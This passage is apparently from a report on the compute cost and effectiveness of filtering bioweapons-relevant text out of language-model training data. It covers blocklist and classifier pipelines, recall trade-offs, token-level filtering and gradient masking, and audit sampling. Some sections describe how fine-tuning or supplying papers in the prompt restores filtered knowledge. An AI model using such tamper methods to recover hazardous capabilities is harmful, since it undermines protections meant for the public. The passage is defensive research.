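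Under either reading, the GPUs used little of their capacity for arithmetic. If the 2,880 hours cover only the scan, each H100 averaged about 7.4 trillion operations a second, or 0.75% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. If they cover every job in the table, the average was 25 trillion, or 2.6%. In training, H100s averaged 558 trillion, or 56%. ModernBERT-large can run faster than it did here. At the speed measured on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, it could process all the flagged text in about 510 GPU-hours, even if flagged documents hold 17% to 20% of the tokens.

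Numerical precision may explain much of the gap. The researchers trained the classifier entirely in 32-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at about 67 trillion operations a second. They don't give the precision used for the scan, but if it was also 32-bit, 7.4 trillion operations a second is 11% of that peak, which is ordinary for a small classifier. At 40% of the 32-bit peak, the scan would have taken about 800 GPU-hours.

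Padding could account for most of the remaining time. If flagged documents average 2,500 tokens and the program pads each one to 8,192, about 70% of the computation is on padding. The scan would then take about 2,600 GPU-hours, close to the actual 2,880. Padding and 32-bit arithmetic also tend to occur together, because the fast software that removes padding usually requires 16-bit numbers. These two ordinary settings could produce nearly the whole gap, but the estimate depends on several guesses, so the close match doesn't prove that they did.

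The GPUs may also have been idle while the blocklist filter ran, if it ran on the same machines. An efficient matching program needs less than ten core-hours for 550 billion tokens, but a simple one that searched for each of the 6,178 terms separately, at a billion characters a second, would need about 5,200. Ten machines with eight GPUs each might have 1,000 processor cores in total, so the simple program could have left 80 GPUs idle for about five hours, or longer if the search was slower.

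Storage is a less likely cause because even a single disk could deliver the text in under two hours, though many small files or slow decompression would take longer. Uneven distribution of the work can waste more time. If one GPU receives unusually many long documents, the other 79 finish early and sit idle while the group still pays for them.

O'Brien and colleagues had little reason to remove these inefficiencies. CoreWeave, a GPU rental company, had donated the processors they used to develop the filters, and the run took only a day and a half. The team has released its filtering code, so another group could time each stage on a few million documents to see how the hours were divided. Until someone publishes such a test, the 2,880 GPU-hours are best treated as what a working but unoptimised pipeline can take, not as what the method requires.

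A group can avoid the idle time by running the blocklist on ordinary CPU machines and saving the flagged documents before renting GPUs. Sorting documents by length and using 16-bit arithmetic would help here too, although small changes in scores may matter more than usual at a threshold as low as 0.0105.

Filtering also took a smaller share of compute when measured against the whole project instead of a single training run. The page for the baseline model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists 18 related models. They come from four training runs on 500 billion tokens each and eight final phases on 50 billion each, with some further adjustments. At the reported speed, those runs and final phases took about 68,000 GPU-hours, so a filtering run of 2,880 GPU-hours adds about 4%. One scan can serve several filtered models because both published thresholds can be applied to the same set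 of scores.

### The reference job with and without a blocklist

The table applies the cost formula to the reference job of one trillion tokens, with a 400-million-parameter classifier that reads each document in full. It excludes the cost of building the classifier and the cost of the blocklist, which adds between $10 and $200.

| | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads everything, 40% utilisation | about 560 | about $2,000 | 3 days |
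| Classifier reads 17% of tokens, 40% utilisation | about 95 | about $340 | half a day |
| Classifier reads everything, 5% utilisation | about 4,500 | about $16,000 | 23 days |
| Classifier reads 17% of tokens, 5% utilisation | about 760 | about $2,700 | 4 days |

The blocklist saves about 80% of the cost in both cases, which is about $1,600 if the classifier runs at 40% utilisation and about $13,000 at 5%. A group at 40% utilisation could spend the $1,600 to have the classifier read every document, so that gaps in the keyword list no longer limit recall. It would have to retrain the classifier on pages without listed terms and accept some additional false alarms. At 5% utilisation, many groups would keep the blocklist rather than spend the $13,000.

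Utilisation affects cost more than the blocklist does. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, a trillion tokens would take about 5,200 GPU-hours and cost $18,000, nine times the cost of running an efficient classifier over the whole corpus. A group with limited engineering time should therefore speed up the classifier first, then decide whether it still needs to reduce the amount of text.

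The decision is easier when the second stage is a large-model judge. The blocklist saves about $125,000 of the $150,000 per trillion tokens that the 32-billion-parameter judge would otherwise cost. The remaining $25,500 is more than ten times the cost of an efficient classifier scan, so a blocklist alone is a poor first stage for a judge. A small classifier that passed on only 1% of the text would reduce the judge's cost to $1,500.

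### What other developers disclose

OpenAI uses filters for weapons-related text but has published little about them. Its *gpt-oss*, the document that accompanies the open-weight models of that name, describes a training corpus of trillions of tokens from which the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. OpenAI reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had made for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It didn't have to build those filters again, but it would still have had to scan any text that it hadn't already scored.

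*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), in which OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make these models by further training, reports that the company also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. This needs no classifier, because a program can drop half of a dataset without reading it. But it is much less precise than filtering, since a hazardous document is as likely to stay as a harmless one.

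According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the data pipeline for the company's later GPT-5 models instead combines safety classifiers with the Moderation API, OpenAI's service for detecting harmful content. The only example it gives of material to be filtered out is explicit content, such as sexual content involving minors. It doesn't specify whether the classifiers also screen for weapons-related text, or whether they run one after the other or each process the whole corpus.

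Other developers are no more specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes its filters but gives no compute figures. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) mentions that the Chinese company Moonshot says it filtered the data for a new version of its Kimi model. He considers the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks weak and worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models.

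None of these descriptions gives the size of the filtering model, the share of text escalated to the second stage, the fraction of documents removed or the GPU-hours, so an outsider can't estimate the cost even to within a factor of 100. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss, for example, is compatible with an efficient pipeline like the one in the table, which would cost about $1,750 to run on a corpus of five trillion tokens. It is also compatible with a 400-million-parameter classifier that reads everything, which would cost $10,000, or a 32-billion-parameter judge, which would cost $750,000.

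O'Brien and colleagues attribute the general secrecy about training data to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Both are good reasons for a company not to list its sources, but weaker reasons to withhold the GPU-hours a scan used or the share of documents it removed, because those figures would reveal very little about where the text came from.

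## How much recall is needed and what it costs

Lowering a filter's threshold raises recall with almost no extra compute, so the main drawback is that the filter deletes more harmless text.

### What 98% recall leaves behind

O'Brien and colleagues reported 98% recall for their blocklist on a rather easy test. Suppose one million of the reference job's one billion documents are hazardous, a base rate of 0.1%. A filter with 98% recall removes 980,000 of them and leaves 20,000. If the filter also flags 1% of the 999 million harmless documents, it deletes about 10 million of those, and its precision is only 9%.

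The table shows how changing the threshold reduces one loss but increases the other. It assumes a hypothetical classifier whose scores follow a bell curve for each kind of document, with the curves spaced so that 98% recall comes with a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Recall | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | 0.2 million | 80% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 million | 48% |
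| 95% | 50,000 | 3 million | 23% |
| 98% | 20,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 20 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 98 million | 1% |

Raising the filter's recall from 90% to 95% deletes about 43 more harmless documents for each additional hazardous one it catches. Going from 98% to 99% deletes 1,000, and going from 99% to 99.9% deletes nearly 9,000. These figures assume that the filter's scores follow bell curves, which real scores don't do neatly, so they only illustrate how steeply harmless deletions rise with recall.

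How high a recall a developer should aim for depends on how easily it can replace the deleted text. If a filter removes a fraction f of the tokens, the developer has to scan 1/(1 − f) times as much text to end up with the same amount. At 98% recall, the hypothetical filter removes 1.1% of the corpus, which adds about $22 to a $2,000 classifier scan. At 99.9% recall, it removes 10% and adds about $220. A blocklist that removes 17% of the tokens requires 20% more scanning, but at $10 per trillion tokens the extra scanning costs only $2.

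For ordinary web text, deleting too much and scanning more text to replace it takes less compute than running a classifier to recover the documents flagged by mistake. This only works while there is more text to scan. A company that already trains on all the good text it can find has no replacement, and neither does anyone who deletes a large part of the virology literature. O'Brien and colleagues made up for the text missing from their main corpus by training on the remaining documents for slightly more than one pass.

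### What filtering did to the trained models

The best evidence on how much filtering is enough comes from the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. The table gives the models' scores for every combination of filters. "Both stages" means the blocklist followed by the classifier. Random guessing scores 25% on the proxy questions.

| Filter on main corpus | Filter on final-phase corpus | Proxy, multiple choice | Proxy, no choices shown | Proxy average | General average |
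|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The proxy questions are a subset of WMDP-Bio. A model can score 46% on the full benchmark by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the full benchmark, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model trained with only the blocklist scored 39.9%, below the 46% from always choosing the longest answer.

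The blocklist alone cut the average lead over guessing by two thirds, from 14.7 points to 4.9. Using both stages throughout left a lead of 5.5 points. Each test has about 900 to 1,100 questions, so the sampling error on the average is roughly one point, and the four filtered models are practically indistinguishable on proxy knowledge. The blocklist, which takes little compute, supplied the recall, as the first stage must in any such pipeline. The GPU classifier then restored harmless text, clearing about 3.9 million flagged documents in the final-phase corpus with no clear effect on proxy knowledge.

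The benchmark evidence that this text was useful is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of the difference in general scores comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the models score from 47.1% to 54.1%. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on it instead of 47.1%, so the test seems noisy. Without LAMBADA, the general averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 58.3% for the blocklist and 59.2% for both stages. A group with no GPUs to spare could therefore get nearly all the protection from the blocklist alone, though it might lose about one point in general ability.

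### Fine-tuning and information in the prompt

Low scores mean little for an open-weight model if a user can restore the missing knowledge without much compute. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models (training them further) on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models protected only by techniques applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those techniques but did not raise the filtered models' proxy scores.

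An attack of this size took 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost around $120 at the H100 price used here. Compute is therefore no obstacle to an attacker. The researchers think getting good training data may be, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

Other experiments found much less resistance. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens. Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they measured. A model can quickly pick up the style of medical papers, which improves its predictions, without learning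 the facts it would need to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi also used the fastest of several fine-tuning settings for each model.

Fine-tuning speed may not measure missing knowledge at all. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a change to a model's attention weights that leaves its outputs the same. After this change, the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues' study relearned more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Slow relearning therefore depends partly on how the weights are arranged and does not prove that a filter had high recall.

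Filtering also fails when someone supplies the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together. Higher filter recall would not help, because the prompt supplies the missing fact.

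### Filtering tokens instead of documents

At 9% precision, a document filter deletes ten harmless pages for every hazardous one, and even a correctly flagged page may be mostly harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried two methods. In loss masking, the model processes the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each of these tokens, so the model doesn't receive them as input.

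They used medicine as a proxy because models small enough for their budget can learn some of it. The filter was meant to remove clinical knowledge, drugs, virology and human physiology but keep the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Training a token classifier requires labels for single tokens, which hardly exist. Rathi and Radford made them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They applied a published autoencoder to Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google. The labelling took four steps:

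1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided from the description whether the feature was medical. After a quality check, 600 medical features remained.
2. A program labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded very strongly to it.
3. It then added neighbouring tokens to which at least one medical feature responded at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. In this way the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
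4. The researchers drew 8.2 million labelled tokens from 128,000 documents, half of them medical, and used them to train a much smaller classifier.

The small classifier consists of two language models, one that reads left to right and one that reads right to left, and a linear formula that uses both to score each token. Scoring a token such as "virus" requires context from both sides, since it may belong to medicine or computer security. Rathi and Radford compared several designs on held-out web pages.

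| Network under the linear formula | F1 on web pages |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa-style encoder, 65 million | 0.83 |
| Two-directional model, 61 million per direction | 0.88 |
| The same, with half its training text from medical papers | 0.88 |
| The same, 113 million | 0.89 |
| The same, 224 million | 0.89 |

A small network trained for the task was more accurate than a general encoder several times its size. When each classifier filtered the same share of tokens, the more accurate ones were also better filters.

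The paper describes the classifier as cheap but gives no price, so the figures here are estimates from the usual formulas. If the final version has 224 million parameters in each direction, it uses about 900 million FLOPs per token. Scanning a trillion tokens would then take about 630 H100-hours at 40% utilisation and cost $2,200, roughly as much as a full scan with ModernBERT-large. Training the two networks would take about 35 GPU-hours, and labelling the documents with Gemma would probably take fewer than ten. Storing the results at one bit per token would take only 125 gigabytes for a trillion tokens.

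Running a blocklist before this classifier would have saved little compute when filtering for medicine, since only 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. It should save much more when filtering for weapons-relevant text.

### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, based on how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's error in predicting medical text. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Both figures grew with model size.

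These ratios can be converted to model sizes by assuming that compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On that assumption, the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, which corresponds to a slowdown of about 890, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending the trend beyond the trained models.

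The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably drop, except for a slight loss in biology with token filtering. When asked common health questions, the token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One wrote that bullying and social media cause botulism. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did. About half the tokens in the documents that the document classifier removed were not medical.

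Token filtering was also harder to undo with fine-tuning than document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, a token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model treated with RMU, a method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. A document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison and found a smaller advantage. Their token-filtered models needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as their document-filtered ones, with the largest difference at one billion parameters.

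One weakness of medicine as a proxy is that it makes up nearly a fifth of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, about 200 times the base rate assumed above, so precision matters much less than it would for a rare hazard. Most tokens flagged for a rare hazard would be false positives, but each would remove only a few words from the training data, instead of the page that document filtering would remove. That should make low thresholds more practical, though nobody seems to have tried token filtering on weapons-relevant text.

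### How much label errors matter

Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and trained new models. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the error rate was high. Filtering produced the 7,000-fold slowdown even though their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens.

Lowering the threshold made up for some of the errors. A threshold low enough to remove nearly all medical text also removed much harmless text. Larger models still learned other subjects reasonably well from what remained, but less well than with a milder filter. Training on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run eliminated about nine tenths of the slowdown.

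Token classifiers worked better with crude training labels than document classifiers did. Giving every token the label of its whole document or sentence made the filter only slightly worse. A large token classifier trained on a small one's labels, including its mistakes, also became more accurate than the small one, whereas a large document classifier trained the same way did not. A group that has only document labels could therefore still build a token filter.

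In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied recall directly. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish while leaving a growing share of the Spanish stories in the data. The filter's benefit shrank quickly when even a few percent remained. A language is an extreme case, because every Spanish story teaches the same vocabulary and grammar. A laboratory protocol may appear on only a few pages, and if the filter catches those, missing other pages on the same subject may matter less.

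No one appears to have measured how a model's weapons-relevant knowledge changes with a filter's recall, so any recall target, such as 98%, is a guess. The experiment would be simple for a group that has already built a filter, but it would require a separate training run for each recall level tested. Before each run, the group would return a known fraction of the removed documents to the corpus.

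### Using the labels to steer training

A developer can also keep the hazardous documents and use their labels during training. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which collects unwanted knowledge in one part of the network and then erases that part. The developer reserves a few of the network's units for hazardous knowledge and sorts the corpus into three groups.

- **Documents labelled hazardous** change only the reserved units.
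- **Documents labelled harmless** pass through the network with the reserved units switched off, so the model learns to do without them.
- **Uncertain documents** train the whole network in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero. The method tolerates missed labels because the reserved units already handle hazardous material best, so most of what the model learns from an unlabelled hazardous document is also stored in them. In the Spanish experiment, the method lost its effect much more slowly than filtering as the share of missed stories grew, although it did somewhat worse on English. Less knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, but the largest model in that test had only 64 million parameters.

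Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the model knew less biology than one trained with a filter. It needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology, compared with 85 million for a model whose filter had removed only biology articles and 13 million for a model treated with RMU. A model whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science needed 92 million too. The method takes about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. On O'Brien and colleagues' training run of about $55,000, that would add $3,300, which is more than an efficient classifier scan of a trillion tokens would cost, and the developer would still have to pay for labels.

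Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus and then, after every 50 training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed text. They drew the sample from the most medical 5% of the corpus, so this stage depends more on precision than recall. The suppression steps add about 2% to the number of training steps. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. An H100 at 40% utilisation could process that many tokens in about half a minute, so the barrier is still low on this measure.

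Token inoculation lets a model learn hazardous content but trains it to withhold that content from users. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) placed a marker before each hazardous sentence while they trained existing models further on the WMDP papers. A program scored every sentence by its meaning, and 40.5% of the corpus scored high enough to be marked. The researchers then trained the models to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent, as it always is for users of the finished model.

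On a model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced the WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because the model refused to answer. Its average on three groups of general questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the same model only to refuse lowered its WMDP-Bio score to 1.9%, but also lowered its general average to 47.9%. When the model trained for selective refusal had to write its own answers, it refused 88% of the hazardous questions and also 30% of ordinary virology questions.

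A missed sentence probably matters less with this method than in filtering, because the model learns what to refuse from the questions. But the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, and Lee and colleagues designed the method only for models that a company runs on its own servers. It cannot replace a filter for a model that anyone can download.

### Measuring recall on text that passed the filter

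To measure recall on real text, a developer has to sample the documents that the filter passed. In the example with 98% recall, 20,000 of the 989 million documents that pass are hazardous, or about one in 49,000, so a random sample has to be large to contain any.

Two rules of thumb give the sample size. If a random sample of n documents contains no hazardous ones, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If it contains k hazardous ones, the margin of error is about 2/√k of the estimated rate, which is 40% for 25 hazardous documents and 20% for 100. The table applies these rules to the example, using the earlier batch prices for 1,000-token documents with 1,000-token instructions.

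| What the sample can show | Documents to read | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall above 90%, if it contains no hazardous documents | 30,000 | $3 | $60 | $310 |
| Recall above 98%, if it contains no hazardous documents | 150,000 | $15 | $310 | $1,500 |
| Recall between about 97% and 99% (25 finds) | 1.2 million | $130 | $2,500 | $13,000 |
| Recall between about 97.6% and 98.4% (100 finds) | 4.9 million | $510 | $10,000 | $51,000 |

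A filter with exactly 98% recall would fail the test in the second row 95% of the time, because it would leave an average of three hazardous documents in a sample of 150,000. A filter with 99.8% recall would pass about three times in four. The developer also needs to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter caught, but a small sample of the flagged documents is enough, since 9% of them are hazardous.

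Experts can't do this reading alone. If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs five minutes per document, 150,000 documents would take 12,500 hours and cost $1.25 million. If a model judge reads them first and wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, the experts only have to check about 150 documents, for about $1,250. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the whole audit would cost about $1,600, a little less than an efficient classifier scan. For the sample of 1.2 million documents, the experts would cost about $10,500, four times as much as the judge.

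The judge will also miss some hazardous documents, so the audit will undercount the filter's misses. A developer can estimate the share the judge misses by mixing known hazardous documents into the sample. If the judge finds 80% of them, the filter's true number of misses is about 1.25 times the audit's count. The known documents have to resemble the ones a filter is likely to miss, such as forum posts, translations and badly scanned pages. Using scientific papers would overstate the judge's recall, as it did the blocklist's.

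A classifier can make the search for missed documents far cheaper. Suppose a blocklist passed ten million documents, about 200 of them hazardous, and a small classifier scores them all for around $20. If the 100,000 highest-scoring documents include 90% of the hazardous ones, or about 180, Claude Sonnet 5.5 can read those 100,000 for about $200 and find most of the 180. Having it read all ten million would cost over $20,000. The classifier's training data would have to include some pages that contain none of the blocklist's terms.

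This shortcut can show that a filter is bad but not that it is good, because it misses any document that neither the blocklist nor the classifier flags. Only the random sample includes those documents in proportion to their number. A group could therefore start with the shortcut, fix the gaps it finds, and use the random sample once the filter seems ready.

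## Whether academic groups can afford to filter

O'Brien and colleagues call the compute for filtering negligible because their most expensive pipeline added only 0.83% to the FLOPs for training a model. This suggests that any group that can train a model can also afford to filter its training data, provided that four assumptions hold, which an academic group should check. Filtering must take a small share of compute for small models too, FLOPs must be a good predictor of cost, the group must have enough GPUs, and the GPU scan must be the main expense.

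### Filtering as a share of training compute

A group may scan more text than it trains on. If a classifier with p parameters scans S tokens, and a model with P parameters then trains on D tokens, the scan takes 2pS FLOPs and the training 6PD, so

**filtering ÷ training = (p ÷ 3P) × (S ÷ D).**

The table applies this to a classifier with 400 million parameters that reads everything.

| Parameters of the trained model | Scan and training use the same tokens | Scan of 15 trillion tokens, training on 500 billion |
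|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.2% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 2% | 57% |
| 1 billion | 13% | 400% |
| 100 million | 133% | 4,000% |

The published 0.83% is therefore low largely because the model was large. If O'Brien and colleagues had trained a model with one billion parameters on the same text, the same filtering would have added nearly 6%. With 100 million parameters, it would have added about 57%.

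Academic experiments often use models from the lower half of the table. Rathi and Radford's smallest model had 61 million parameters, and their largest token classifier had about seven times as many. Scanning the smallest model's training text with that classifier would take two and a half times as much compute as training the model. But at 20 tokens per parameter, the model needs only 1.2 billion tokens, which the classifier could scan in under one H100-hour at 40% utilisation. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the scan adds only 0.2% to the training compute but takes 8,400 GPU-hours and costs $29,500.

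Academic groups can mostly avoid the factor of 30 in the last column. Developers who search for unusually good text have to scan far more than they keep, but a hazard filter keeps nearly everything, so a group can pick its 500 billion tokens first and scan only slightly more than that. It can also save compute by running the hazard scan after the other cleaning steps. Hugging Face had roughly 36 trillion tokens after its basic quality rules, 20 trillion after removing near-duplicates within each crawl, and 15 trillion in the finished collection. Scanning the 36 trillion for hazards would have taken 2.4 times as much compute as scanning the final 15 trillion. Scanning everything makes sense mainly for a group that wants to publish scores or a filtered corpus for others to use.

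### FLOPs and the actual bill

Three groups have published the GPU time for a large scan with a neural classifier. The table compares the GPU-hours they used per trillion corpus tokens with the number the FLOP formula predicts at 40% utilisation. The costs again assume $3.50 per GPU-hour.

| Scan | Predicted GPU-hours | Actual GPU-hours | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, educational value | about 155 | about 400 | $1,400 |
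| *Essential-Web v1.0*, twelve categories | about 530 | about 3,750 | $13,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biological hazards | about 100 | about 5,200 | $18,000 |

The formula predicts the fewest GPU-hours for the hazard scan, because the classifier read only the documents that the blocklist had flagged, but this scan took the most. The actual time was 2.6 times the prediction at Hugging Face, 7 times at Essential AI and more than 50 times for the hazard scan.

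These three jobs differ too much for the table to show which method uses the least compute. Hugging Face's encoder probably skipped the end of every long page, while Essential AI's model processed whole documents and generated its labels as text. In the hazard scan, the classifier processed perhaps 17% of the text, so it would have used about 30,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens processed, though that run may have included other work. The jobs also ran on different chips, and none of the figures seems to include building the classifier.

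A group therefore can't use any row as a reliable estimate of its own cost. An efficient scan with a 400-million-parameter classifier should take about 560 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, but the slowest published one took 5,200, so the compute needed for an untested pipeline is uncertain by a factor of about nine. Timing the pipeline on one billion tokens would remove most of that uncertainty. The test would take between half and five GPU-hours and cost less than $20.

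The rise in rental prices adds a smaller uncertainty, mainly for groups that must apply for money long before they spend it. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives rents from Silicon Data. At those rents, a $10,000 grant would have bought about 5,000 H100-hours in January 2026 but only about 3,300 by August.

### What academic groups have

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Grants have also become harder to get in the United States, where the National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26% a year earlier.

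*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers, and papers on pretraining reported significantly more GPUs than others. The median may be a little low, since only about one paper in six gave a number. Among surveyed first authors whose papers did, 46% said they had used more GPUs than they reported. The most common GPU was Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100.

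Shared university machines can help. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, again mostly A100s. Few users need a GPU all the time, so a group willing to wait could probably use many more than four GPUs for a week or two.

National programmes offer much larger amounts. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot gives researchers free computing time from government centres and companies. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Small "Start-Up" requests need only a short project description and get an answer within two weeks, according to NAIRR Pilot (2025) slides. Larger requests need a proposal of up to three pages, which reviewers assess about once a month. A 2024 copy of the NAIRR Pilot's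 *Frequently Asked Questions* lists no upper limit on requests, though projects compete for a limited pool.

Some of the companies' contributions indicate the size of that pool. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* announces that the company is contributing one million H100-hours. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a weaker source because it is a grant-advice company's post, describes Nvidia's contribution as at least four DGX machines for at least a month. A DGX machine normally has eight GPUs, so this would be about 23,000 GPU-hours.

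The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource lets each applicant on its basic route request 10,000 GPU-hours. UKRI, the national research funder, requires applicants to use them within three months, which is equivalent to four or five GPUs running continuously for that period. The basic route includes no money for salaries or other expenses. A larger route offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, but UKRI closed that call in January 2026. European researchers can also apply to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking for time on shared supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland. LUMI's AMD processors are closely related to those that Godey and colleagues used for their quality scan.

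Access is still uneven. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users on the national machines and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The programmes are also changing, so a group that starts a project now can't be sure which rules will apply when it needs the GPUs. The NSF award behind ACCESS, an older system for allocating supercomputer time, ends in 2027. In September 2026 the agency gave $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, which is meant to turn the pilot into what NSF calls a "sustained national capability".

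### Budgets for three sizes of corpus

The next table gives the cost of scanning three corpora with an efficient scan and a slow one. The smallest corpus has 10 billion tokens, enough to train a model with about 500 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The main corpus of O'Brien and colleagues has 500 billion, and Hugging Face's FineWeb has 15 trillion. The efficient scan runs a 400-million-parameter classifier on every token at 40% utilisation. The slow scan takes 5,200 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the rate of the published hazard scan.

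| Corpus | Efficient scan | Time on four H100s | Slow scan | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 6 GPU-hours, $20 | 1.4 hours | 52 GPU-hours, $180 | 13 hours |
| 500 billion tokens | 280 GPU-hours, $1,000 | 3 days | 2,600 GPU-hours, $9,200 | 27 days |
| 15 trillion tokens | 8,400 GPU-hours, $29,500 | 88 days | 79,000 GPU-hours, $275,000 | over 2 years |

Almost any group with a GPU can filter ten billion tokens, even with a badly tuned program. A group with four H100s can filter 500 billion tokens without outside help. Four A100s could also do it, in about nine days at the same utilisation. A slow program would occupy the four H100s for most of a month, which is tolerable for a group that owns them. A group that relies on shared machines and has no cloud budget might prefer to apply for a small compute allocation.

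Whether an academic group can filter 15 trillion tokens depends on how efficiently the program runs. An efficient scan just fits into the 10,000 GPU-hours of the basic British route, but if utilisation fell from 40% to 33%, the allocation would run out before the scan finished. The slow scan would need the larger type of grant. Running a blocklist first and scanning only the 17% of the text it passes on cuts the efficient scan to about 1,400 GPU-hours, or 15 days on four H100s, but lowers recall.

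Groups without GPUs can still filter with methods that run on CPUs. At the earlier prices, a keyword scan of 15 trillion tokens would cost between $150 and $3,000, and a fastText scan would cost about $1,200.

### Storage, engineers and experts

The GPU scan is often one of the smaller expenses in a filtering project. Storage rarely adds much if the group starts from a finished public corpus. Hugging Face's 15-trillion-token corpus takes up 44 terabytes, which fit on three large hard disks. A university could download it in about ten hours with a 10-gigabit connection at full speed, or in four days with a 1-gigabit connection. Cloud storage costs more. Assuming prices close to common list prices, $20 per terabyte per month for storage and $80 per terabyte for moving data out, the corpus would cost about $880 a month to keep and $3,500 to move out once. The group can avoid moving most of the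 data by scanning the text where it is stored and downloading only the scores, which fill 60 gigabytes for 15 billion documents at four bytes each.

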